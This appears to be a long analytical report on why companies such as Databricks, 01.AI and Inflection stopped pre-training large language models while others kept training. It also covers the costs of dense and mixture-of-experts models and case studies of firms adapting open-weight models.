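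Some of these reasons conflict with his other statements. Three months earlier, he had said that chips and funding were not a problem. In interviews within days of each other, he told LatePost that it had taken only a year to go from believing in scaling laws to doubting them, but told 36Kr, whose interview KrASIA translated, that the decision did not come from doubt about scaling laws. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, although much of the improvement came from reasoning training rather than larger pre-training runs.

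DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1 on January 20, 2025, too late to explain this first step. 01.AI had dropped Yi-XLarge about six months before V3, and had told its teams about the move at least a week before. But an earlier DeepSeek model, V2, started a price war among Chinese developers in May 2024, which may have added to the pressure on 01.AI to make its models cheaper.

### From smaller models to none

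In January 2025, 01.AI still intended to pre-train models up to the size of Yi-Lightning, and was working on a second version of that model. But Lee told LatePost that no company should insist on pre-training once its models were no better than open-source ones. He thought open models could not yet replace Yi-Lightning on cost and performance, but said 01.AI would make "pragmatic choices" if that changed.

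By July 2026, 01.AI was no longer building foundation models. Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports that founder Kai-Fu Lee attributed the shift to the "DeepSeek moment" of 2025 and said that building models from scratch made sense only for a few companies with almost unlimited resources. Anyone could download DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on math and coding benchmarks. This is a good explanation for why 01.AI stopped building foundation models altogether, but it doesn't account for the decisions the company made in 2024.

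01.AI now fine-tunes open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen series) and Z.ai (the GLM series). It combines them with software that organizes a client's scattered data so that executives can search it and turn it into charts. Clients run the system on their own premises, and about half of the business comes from outside China, The Next Web reports. The company has about 240 employees.

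01.AI also planned to end public access to the Yi models through its own developer platform by September 3, 2026, according to Daily News' *01.AI to Shut Down Public Developer Platform to Focus on Enterprise Solutions*, an unsigned news digest. Developers could still download the open Yi models elsewhere.

Lee aims to list 01.AI in Hong Kong in 2027, after its fiscal year ends in December, according to The Standard's *Lee Kai-fu's AI unicorn eyes HK IPO next year*. KrASIA's *01.AI targets 2027 IPO* reports that the company had more than 1.5 billion yuan (over $200 million) in orders as of May 2026 and hoped to become profitable that year. Its 2024 revenue was just over 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Orders can take years to turn into revenue, so the two figures don't show how fast the company has grown.

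### Which explanations hold up?

The two companies trained models of similar cost, but their finances were very different. Databricks' revenue in the table is an estimate, calculated backward from its December 2025 revenue and growth rate.

| | Databricks | 01.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Last large model | DBRX (March 2024) | Yi-Lightning (October 2024) |
| GPUs | 3,072 | 2,000 |
| Cost of the final run | $4 million | Over $3 million |
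| Annual revenue, late 2024 | About $3 billion | About $14 million |
| Final run as a share of revenue | About 0.1% | Over 20% |

The cost of one run doesn't explain Databricks' decision, since even the whole $20 million cluster came to less than 1% of its revenue. 01.AI's run was a serious expense, but Lee said at the time that the leading Chinese startups could afford runs of that size.

The cost of keeping up with the frontier was a bigger obstacle. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, more than Databricks' entire revenue. Databricks could have afforded a less ambitious effort. If its $20 million had grown 3.5-fold a year, in line with training costs generally, it would have reached about $245 million in 2026, or 5% of the company's annualized revenue as of December 2025. But that spending would probably have produced another model that trailed the frontier and competed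 with free ones.

Even a modest cluster was too expensive for 01.AI. Lee said that 5,000 to 10,000 chips would cost $200–300 million a year, which was 14 to 21 times the company's revenue. His estimate may be high. The lowest price it implies is about $2.30 per chip-hour ($200 million for 10,000 chips), well above the $1.40 that 01.AI seems to have paid for Yi-Lightning. But even at $1.40, 5,000 chips would have cost about $61 million a year, more than four times its revenue.

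Chinese startups did not have to stop training large models, however. In 2025, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, an MoE model about as large as the planned Yi-XLarge, and the final run probably cost only about $4 million at typical prices. Z.ai also kept training, and by July 2026 its shares had risen more than sixfold since the start of the year, although MiniMax's had fallen by over 40%. Investors were evidently willing to support some companies that kept training.

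The same comparison suggests that a chip shortage is at most a partial explanation. Lee said 01.AI was training on 2,000 GPUs while others had 100,000, and US export controls made it harder to close the gap. But Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek faced the same controls. The controls do not explain Databricks' decision at all, since it is an American company and had no trouble getting 3,072 H100s.

Databricks most likely stopped because free rival models were available and it already had a business helping customers with their data. Customers could get that help as easily with Llama as with DBRX. 01.AI had no such business to return to. When it first scaled back, in 2024, the most likely reasons were low revenue and the expense of larger models. It probably scaled back again because free models as good as its own had been released.

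These conclusions depend heavily on statements by executives, who often spoke long afterward and had a commercial interest in what they said. In January 2025 Lee was answering rumors that 01.AI was short of money, and in July 2026 he was raising funds for a stock market listing. Ghodsi spoke to Newcomer just before a product launch, and Databricks paid for Hiner's trip to the conference where he interviewed Frankle. The release and retirement dates are stronger evidence. They show that a better free model was available to Databricks within weeks of DBRX's launch, and that 01.AI began to withdraw before DeepSeek released V3.

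### Did they switch to dense models?

Neither company gave up MoE models in favor of dense ones. Databricks pointed its DBRX customers to Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model with almost twice as many active parameters as DBRX, but Llama was the stronger model, and nothing suggests that Databricks chose it because it was dense. When Databricks built DBRX, it found that MoE models needed about half as much training compute as dense models of the same quality. For KARL, it started from GLM 4.5 Air, another MoE model.

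01.AI moved in the opposite direction, from dense early open models such as Yi-34B to an MoE design for Yi-Lightning, which it wanted to be faster and cheaper to run. Of the models it now adapts, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 are MoE. Alibaba has released Qwen models of both kinds.

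## Which other companies left, and which kept training?

Databricks and 01.AI stopped training large models mostly because rival models were free, revenue was low, and larger models were expensive. At least six other companies have also stopped, or appear to have.

| Company | Last large model of its own | Date and form of withdrawal | Stated reason | Business since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (US) | Inflection-2.5 | March 2024; Microsoft hired most of the staff | Would not compete to build next-generation models | AI systems for companies |
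| Snowflake (US) | Arctic, 480 billion parameters | After April 2024; no announcement | None | Data platform with other developers' models |
| Adept (US) | Fuyu-Heavy | June 2024; Amazon hired its co-founders | Would have had to spend too much effort on fundraising | Software agents for office work |
| Character.AI (US) | Kaiju, up to 110 billion parameters | August 2024; Google hired its founders | Good models were available from others | Chat app with fictional characters |
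| Aleph Alpha (Germany) | Luminous | September 2024; kept only small models | A European language model was not enough of a business | AI software for companies and governments |
| Baichuan (China) | Baichuan 4 | Gradual, 2024–25; built a 2025 model on Alibaba's Qwen | Had spread itself too thin | Medical AI |

Snowflake, a competitor of Databricks, is the least certain case. It never said it was withdrawing, but in December 2025 it signed a $200 million deal to offer Anthropic's models. Baichuan's exit is hard to date. In a 2024 article translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, KrASIA reported that two of China's six leading model startups had cut back their pre-training teams, but it did not name the startups. They may have been 01.AI and Baichuan.

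### Inflection and Character.AI

Inflection had more money than almost any other AI startup of its time. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, about seven times as many as Databricks used for DBRX. On March 7, 2024, it released Inflection-2.5, which it described as close to GPT-4. Its chatbot, Pi, had about six million monthly users, but Pi was free and Inflection had very little revenue.

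Twelve days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff followed them. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. That was less than half of what Inflection had raised. Sean White, who took over as Inflection's chief executive, told TechCrunch in November that the company would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

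Character.AI, which had a popular product, was founded by Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on chatbots at Google. It raised $150 million in March 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. In August 2024 both founders returned to Google with some of their researchers, and Google took a non-exclusive license to the company's technology. *The Wall Street Journal* put the price at $2.7 billion, so investors made a good return.

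Character.AI had just lost the people best able to pre-train a new model. KrASIA described the company as moving away from pre-training to concentrate on post-training and its app. In its own announcement, the company said only that it would make greater use of other developers' models "alongside our own".

Character.AI and Databricks could use free models instead of training their own. Free models explain Inflection's exit less well, because Inflection had been trying to match GPT-4, and no free model did so in March 2024. Low revenue explains its exit better.

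Both deals also moved researchers to a company that kept training models, as did Amazon's deal with Adept and Alibaba's with 01.AI. In half of the eight withdrawals, counting Databricks and 01.AI, a much larger company hired people who had built the models. The startup's exit is therefore weak evidence of whether training was worthwhile for the company that hired them.

### Five companies that kept training

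Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Mistral all started between 2019 and 2023, and all were still small when the others began to leave.

| Company | Main funding | Chips | Parent or other business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Over $1 billion in February 2024, led by Alibaba | H800s for Kimi K2 | None |
| Z.ai | Private rounds, including from state-backed funds; about $560 million from its January 2026 listing | Under US trade restrictions since January 2025; has used Huawei chips for some training | None |
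| MiniMax | $600 million in March 2024, led by Alibaba; about $620 million from its January 2026 listing | H800s | Its own chat and video apps |
| DeepSeek | Its parent paid for V3 and R1 | 2,048 H800s for V3 | High-Flyer, a hedge fund |
| Mistral | €600 million in June 2024; €1.7 billion in September 2025, led by the chip-equipment maker ASML | Nvidia chips, with no export restrictions | None |

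The Chinese companies that kept training faced much the same market as 01.AI and Baichuan. According to KrASIA, the leading startups were worth around 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) each in 2024, and their recent funding rounds averaged 5 billion yuan ($700 million). Baichuan raised about that much in July 2024, at about that valuation.

They also faced the same price war. An account manager at one AI company told 36Kr that most developers' revenue from business customers had halved in the first half of 2024. A client of one startup cut its offer to a tenth of the original price after Meta released Llama 2. An investor said that the companies and their backers were pessimistic about the next round of fundraising. Guangmi Li, who runs Shixiang Tech, predicted that 80% of companies would give up pre-training.

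Investors have since become much more optimistic. In July 2026, Moonshot was planning to list within six months at a valuation of $30 billion, according to The Next Web. That was about 12 times its valuation in early 2024. DeepSeek was planning to list in 2027. Investors' pessimism in 2024 was a poor predictor of what these companies would be worth two years later, though their success doesn't prove that 01.AI or Baichuan would have done as well by continuing.

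### New developers

New companies have also continued to enter the field. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, former researchers at Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in March 2024, the same month Microsoft hired Inflection's staff. Reflection introduced its first model, Beam, on October 5, 2026, and released the weights on October 16, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*.

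Reflection needed a lot of money to get that far. It raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion, including about $800 million from Nvidia, according to Particle News. By April 2026 its valuation was $25 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). In June it agreed to rent Nvidia GB300 chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month through 2029, a total of $6.3 billion (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). In July it signed a $1 billion contract with the cloud company Nebius.

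Beam accounts for little of this. Its pre-training and main reinforcement learning run together used about 11 million chip-hours. Even at $5 per chip-hour, that would be about $56 million, or 11 days of rent under the SpaceX contract. The contract makes sense only if Reflection intends to train much larger models. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, reports that Reflection plans one for early 2027, though the company had been promising its first model "later this year" since February.

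In Reflection's own tests, Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2, a July model that Z.ai had already replaced in August. Like Databricks in 2024, Reflection has a good open model that others have overtaken, but it has far more money committed to its next one than Databricks did.

Amazon started from a much stronger position, since it had already trained a series of closed models called Nova. Its Ergo model, released on December 1, 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Amazon had assembled the team that built it only 11 months earlier, according to Faisal (2026) in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*.

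In its own tests, Amazon (2026) found that Ergo scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 77.9% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 42.0% for Beam. On Amazon's private set of coding tasks, Ergo beat every other open-weight model but scored well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with 65.4% against 85.3%. A rich company can evidently get close to the best open models within a year without reaching the frontier.

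Amazon can also earn money from Ergo in ways that a startup can't. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of its models, also runs its chip design (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Amazon has optimized Ergo for its own Trainium chips, so customers who use the model on Amazon's cloud add to demand for those chips. They pay $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to Faisal.

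Microsoft also has a cloud business to serve. Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman had joined the company to run, trained a model called MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch, without distilling from another company's models. The model, which the division described in June 2026, has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active (Microsoft AI, 2026). Microsoft had long relied on OpenAI, and until October 2025 their contract restricted Microsoft from pursuing the most advanced AI on its own. Having its own models makes Microsoft less dependent on a supplier that is also a competitor.

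### Will investors fund more open-weight developers?

Reflection's valuation makes the market look generous, but smaller companies have had a very different experience. "Every tier-one VC pretty much said no," according to Mark McQuade, chief executive of the American startup Arcee, in PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026). (VC stands for venture capital.)

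Arcee trained a model anyway. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The Decoder reports that training took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and cost roughly $20 million, about half the venture capital Arcee had raised. That is about $12 per chip-hour, far above normal rental prices, so the $20 million probably includes salaries, data or the two smaller models Arcee trained.

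A startup can therefore still pre-train a large model for a sum that many investors could provide, but paying for the next one is harder. The money Arcee had raised would cover only one more project of that size, while Reflection's $2 billion round alone would pay for a hundred.

Investors have some reason to hesitate, because anyone can run an open-weight model and its developer may earn nothing from its use. In *A powerful new model from startup Reflection*, Olson (2026) reports that open-weight models have at times accounted for most usage on platforms that offer many models, but for only a small proportion of usage among large companies, which spend far more.

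Reflection hopes to make money by helping institutions build private AI systems with its models and their own data. It does not release its datasets or full training pipeline. Olson writes that banks and the Pentagon are wary of Chinese models, so an American developer may win their business even if its models are slightly worse. Reflection has agreements with the US Departments of Energy and War. Jason Warner, who co-founded another such startup, Poolside, also sees great demand for a capable American open model, although he has an interest in saying so.

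Nvidia has a further reason to invest in Reflection. Developers like Reflection rent Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia gains from their growth even if their own profits are poor. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence that Reflection will be profitable than the same sum from an investor that sells nothing to AI developers.

### SpaceX trains models and rents out data centers

SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and now trains the Grok models through its AI division, SpaceXAI. It also rents computing power to other developers, including Anthropic, one of its main competitors.

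At the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus data centers in Memphis had the computing power of about 550,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX kept the rest of Colossus 2 for its own work, including training Grok 5, and planned to expand that site to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s.

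In a stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX presented the arrangement to investors as a way to support its own AI while also serving outside customers. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble connecting it to its other data centers, due to delays in moving data and mismatched chips (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Both accounts could be true. A data center that is awkward to use in one enormous training run can still serve customers well, because inference splits easily into separate jobs.

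Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If Anthropic had received only Colossus 1, that would be about $5.70 an hour per H100 equivalent. The true price is lower because the deal also included part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thought Anthropic might still be paying a large premium.

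The $45 billion was never certain, since either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies later expanded it to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found that the companies had also moved the first date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027 for the first agreement and March 2027 for the second. The earliest exits are therefore in April and May 2027.

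Anthropic's rent has changed SpaceX's finances. SpaceX's AI revenue rose to $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $813 million a year earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*). Even at the original rate, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the quarter, about half of the total. The total also includes revenue from Grok and from Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

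SpaceX's AI business spent $16.4 billion on data centers and other long-term assets in the same quarter. Three months of Anthropic's rent, at the full $3.1 billion a month, would cover 57% of that. SpaceX thus gets Anthropic to pay for much of its expansion, but it also helps train and run models that compete with Grok.

### What separates the companies that stayed?

This comparison covers only eight withdrawals, five companies that stayed, and a handful of entrants, so a factor that seems to separate the groups could easily do so by chance. It is easier to rule out an explanation than to confirm one. The cases are also the well-known ones. The five companies that stayed are included because they are still releasing models, while a startup that kept training until it ran out of money might never have attracted attention.

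Access to chips poorly explains which companies left. Inflection stopped training frontier models even though it could buy as many H100s as it could afford, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek kept going despite having to work around export controls.

The amount a company had raised by early 2024 doesn't separate the companies that left from those that kept training either. Inflection had raised more than Moonshot, and Baichuan had raised about as much as its Chinese rivals. Later funding does separate them, but it was a result of continued training as well as a cause. Investors gave Moonshot and Mistral more money partly because of the models they kept releasing.

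Timing probably mattered more. Most of the withdrawals began in 2024, when prices were collapsing and few customers were paying much for AI. Companies that survived until 2026 found investors and customers far more willing to pay. Z.ai's expenses were more than 11 times its revenue, so it relied more on patient investors than on sales to survive.

A wealthy parent company helps only if it wants its own model. High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's training, and Amazon and Microsoft can easily pay for theirs. But Snowflake and Databricks stopped even though they could have afforded to continue, and so did Aleph Alpha, whose backers included the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Amazon and Microsoft have more to gain from training their own models because they sell computing on a huge scale and would otherwise depend on other developers for the models that run on it.

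Whether a company kept training seems to depend mostly on what it sells. Databricks, Snowflake and Character.AI had products that could run on someone else's model, while Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral mainly offer the models themselves and would have had to find a new business if they had stopped training. This explanation doesn't fully hold, because 01.AI and Baichuan also started out selling models and found other products when they needed them.

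MiniMax is another exception, because it kept training its own models. Its Talkie app lets users chat with fictional characters, as Character.AI's does, so it could also have switched to other developers' models. Unlike Character.AI, MiniMax also sold access to its models and had a video-generation business, and its founder did not leave for Google.

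## When is a smaller or dense model the better choice?

A company that has stopped pre-training still has to decide how many parameters the model it runs should have, and whether that model should use all of them for every token. These are separate choices, but people often confuse them because the largest models today are nearly all MoE and most new dense ones are small. Small models can also be MoE, such as the one with 35 billion parameters that Alibaba released on December 4, 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

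### The same arithmetic, but 30 times the memory

Suppose a company is choosing between an MoE model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and a dense model with 32 billion. Both use about 64 billion FLOPs per token, two for each parameter in use. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the MoE model takes up about 1,000 GB of memory and the dense model 32 GB.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the dense model fits on one chip with room left for users' conversations. The MoE model needs at least 13 chips, and since servers usually hold eight, the company would probably rent 16. At $2 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost about $280,000 a year and one costs about $17,500, even if few people use the model.

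With enough users, most of this difference disappears. To generate a token, a chip has to read the parameters in use from memory, which is slow compared with arithmetic. In the time an H100 takes to read one 8-bit parameter, it could do that parameter's arithmetic for about 300 tokens. Operators therefore process many requests together, so each read serves all of them.

The dense model needs about 300 simultaneous requests to keep its chip fully busy. An MoE model needs many more. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of its 384 experts, so the average expert handles one token in 48. Keeping the experts equally busy would therefore take about 14,000 simultaneous requests (300 × 48).

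Even a small MoE model shows this effect. Alibaba's new one has 256 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, plus one shared by all tokens. On a single Nvidia H200, it generates about 330 tokens a second for one request and 2,660 a second for 64 simultaneous requests, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). Total output rises only eightfold, and each request gets about 42 tokens a second. Part of the reason is that one token needs 3% of the experts, while 64 tokens assigned to experts at random would need about 87% of them, so the chip has to read most of the model at every step.

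A developer with millions of users easily has enough requests to use the full capacity of the chips running a trillion-parameter MoE model. The model then costs about as much per token as the dense 32-billion-parameter model, not counting the time its chips lose to exchanging data, and it should be considerably more capable. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own servers may have only a few dozen requests at once. With the MoE model, it would pay for 16 chips and leave most of their capacity unused, so the dense model is probably the better choice.

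### Dense and MoE models from the same developer

If a company has only one chip, it makes more sense to compare models that need similar amounts of memory. Alibaba's Qwen team released such a pair in April 2026. Qwen3.6-27B is dense, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is an MoE model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

| | Qwen3.6-27B (dense) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (MoE) |
|---|---|---|
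| Active parameters | 27 billion | About 3 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 77.2 | 73.4 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 82.9 | 81.7 |
| MMMU-Pro (a harder version) | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| Tokens per second on one consumer GPU | 30–40 | Over 100 |

The image scores come from Qwen, the coding scores from David's *qwen3.6-27b scores 77.2% on SWE-bench*, and the speeds from Intelligibberish's blog post *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 12* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* shows a similar speed difference between models from two other generations, where the dense model runs at 48 tokens a second and the MoE model at 170.

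In this pair, the dense model got more ability out of a given amount of memory, but it did nine times as much arithmetic per token for a lead of between half a point and four points. It also ran at about a third of the speed, even with a single user, because the chip had to read all 27 billion parameters for every token. A programmer waiting for an answer might well prefer the MoE model, while a company running jobs overnight might prefer the dense one.

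The newest releases weaken the case for dense models. Qwen's December model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, beat the dense Qwen3.8-27B on all eight benchmarks that Qwen published, according to Le Fil IA's *Alibaba publie Qwen4-35B-A3B, modèle à poids ouverts de 35 milliards de paramètres* (2026), an automated French news summary. It scored 61.8 on DeepSWE 1.1, a software engineering test, while Qwen had reported 42.2 for the dense model in August. At 4 bits per parameter, the new model needs 20.5 to 24.7 GB of memory, compared with about 17 GB for a dense model with 27 billion parameters.

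But the two models are four months apart, and Qwen changed both the design and the training in that time. Its dense model improved from 13.3 to 42.2 on the same test between April and August without getting larger. Progress in training seems to matter more at this size than whether a model is dense. Qwen4-35B-A3B is also the first open-weight model in its family, so there is no dense Qwen4 to compare it with yet.

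### Why developers train small models on so much text

The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the cost of training. A developer that expects a lot of customers wants to minimize the cost of training and serving together. With N active parameters and D training tokens, as before, and T tokens processed for users over the model's lifetime:

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

A smaller N makes both terms smaller, but the developer has to increase D to reach the same loss. The next table shows Chinchilla and how much text models half and a quarter of its size would need to match its loss, calculated with the corrected formula. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOPs.

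| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Total after serving 10 trillion tokens | Total after serving 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 14.6 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | About 100 | 0.77 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | About 1,700 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

The half-size model takes 30% more compute to train but saves 70 billion FLOPs on every token it serves, so it uses less compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens. That is not many for a commercial model. 01.AI had to sell at least eight times that many Yi-Lightning tokens for revenue to match the cost of the model's final training run.

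The quarter-size model needs 21 times as much text as Chinchilla, and it becomes a better choice than the half-size model only after serving about 66 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss however long a developer trained it. The last row is the least certain, because it extrapolates to far more text than researchers used in the runs behind the formula.

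In practice, the case for a small model is stronger than the table shows. Chips usually spend more of their time waiting when serving users than when training, so each FLOP tends to cost more in serving. A small model also needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware.

### Three ways to adapt an open-weight model

A company that downloads a model gets the benefit of all this training for free. It can then adapt the model through fine-tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning or a combination.

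To fine-tune a model, the company collects requests paired with good responses. It gives the model each request, has it predict the response one token at a time, and adjusts the parameters to make each correct token more likely. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, but uses far less data.

Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of this by leaving the original parameters alone and training two thin matrices alongside each large one:

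adapted weights = W + BA

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. At rank 64, B is 8,000 by 64 and A is 64 by 8,000, so together they contain about a million numbers, or 1.6% as many as W.

In distillation, another model (the teacher) writes the examples. The company sends it requests, throws out poor answers and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest. If the company can run the teacher itself, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone.

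The teacher can even be the same model with more help or more attempts. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, tried this on company acquisition documents. Its *Tenet Research Preview* reports that no existing model or coding agent Harvey tested met more than 43.8% of the grading criteria. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 met 46.1% when Harvey gave it software for passing parts of the work to other agents. Harvey then fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on records of the model's own most thorough attempts, which raised the score to 60.1%, largely because the model delegated more of the reading.

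Reinforcement learning needs no model answers, only tasks and a way to score attempts at them. Harvey used it for its main experiment, a model called Tenet that it launched in August 2026. It started with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and worked with Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open-weight models for others. The training repeated these steps:

1. The model received a short request, like one from a partner at a law firm, along with a folder of client documents. Harvey had about 1,750 such tasks.
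2. It made eight separate attempts at the task, in which it searched the folder, read documents and wrote a finished piece of work.
3. Another model, Kimi 2.6, graded each attempt on about 50 yes-or-no criteria. The score combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for a perfect result.
4. The software compared each attempt with the other seven.
5. It adjusted the LoRA matrices to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each adjustment used 64 attempts, eight for each of eight tasks.

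The comparison in the fourth step works roughly like this:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group spread

If the eight attempts average 0.60 with a spread of 0.10, an attempt that scores 0.75 has an advantage of +1.5, and one that scores 0.50 has an advantage of −1. The model therefore learns from differences between its own attempts, so it learns nothing from a task if all eight are equally bad.

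Kimi K3's MoE design made this harder. Harvey had to adapt about 500,000 expert matrices. It also had to deal with small rounding differences between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them, since these can change which expert the router chooses. Harvey recorded the router's choices and reused them in training. Rounding differences can also harm a dense model, but it has no router for them to affect.

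### What did Harvey get for its money?

The training used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, or around 220,000 chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, that is about $1.1 million, roughly 4% of the $29 million that pre-training Kimi K3 may have cost. The $1.1 million excludes salaries, fees to Harvey's partners and data from human experts, which Harvey calls crucial.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
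|---|---|---|
| LAB, Harvey's test of long legal tasks | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX Agents, corporate law | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| Redline Bench, contract negotiation | 49.3% | 55.5% |
| PRBench, hard questions in law and finance | 36.0% | 36.8% |

On the two LAB tests, work passes only if it meets every criterion. Fireworks puts the average cost of attempting a LAB task at $5.62 for Kimi K3 and $5.92 for Tenet. Divided by the pass rates, that comes to about $52 per fully correct piece of work for Kimi K3 and about $30 for Tenet. Tenet still missed at least one criterion in four out of five tasks, so a lawyer would have to check everything it wrote. The comparison is also inexact because the Kimi K3 score comes from another tester's runs.

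The other gains are less impressive than they look. LAB Contracts has only 50 held-out tasks, so one task is worth two percentage points. On APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own software but compared it with a published score for Kimi K3. When Harvey ran the original Kimi K3 in the same software, it scored 67.5%, so more than half of the 15-point gain came from the software rather than the training. The PRBench difference was not statistically significant.

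Harvey also used a small dense model, Qwen3.8-27B, for the narrower job of searching a law firm's past work. The test collection contained about 100 million tokens of invented client files. The model explored the files in advance, wrote about a million tokens of notes, and then learned the material through distillation and reinforcement learning on data it had generated. Harvey reports that the trained model performed about as well as leading frontier models at 90% lower cost per query. This seems a good use for a small model, because the task is repetitive and a firm can supply the facts it needs. But each firm would presumably have to train its own model, and train it further as the files changed.

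### Harvey's margins and Cursor's coding model

Harvey had an urgent reason to look for cheaper models. Its gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about minus 50% by June, when it was spending about $1.50 to deliver each dollar of revenue, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Its token usage has grown twentyfold this year, and both OpenAI and Anthropic charge business customers for usage on top of their basic fees.

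The margin became positive after Harvey launched Tenet and made other changes to how it used AI, so its delivery costs must have fallen by at least a third relative to revenue. These figures come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and nobody has published how much of the improvement was due to Tenet. On LAB, Tenet cost slightly more per task than the original Kimi K3, so the training itself probably didn't save money. It more likely made an open-weight model good enough to replace closed ones on more of Harvey's work.

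The coding company Cursor put much more computing into adapting Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into its own model, Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), it first continued Kimi K2.5's pre-training with an emphasis on code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in settings that closely imitated real Cursor sessions. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush adds that lower loss after this pre-training led to better results from the reinforcement learning, so the quality of the starting model still matters.

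Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5 as well. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, a coding test in several programming languages, it scored 79.8%, compared with 80.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Cursor's *Composer*. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at the command line, it and Opus 4.7 both scored about 69%, well below GPT-5.5's 82.7%. Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

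Starting from Kimi K2.5 saved Cursor only about 15% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, since Cursor says the other 85% went into its own additional training. Moonshot used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to pre-train Kimi K2, the model K2.5 was built on. If that was at most 15% of the total, Cursor used at least 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would cost about $24 million at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. Starting from Kimi also spared Cursor the work of collecting web data and running the experiments that come before a large pre-training run.

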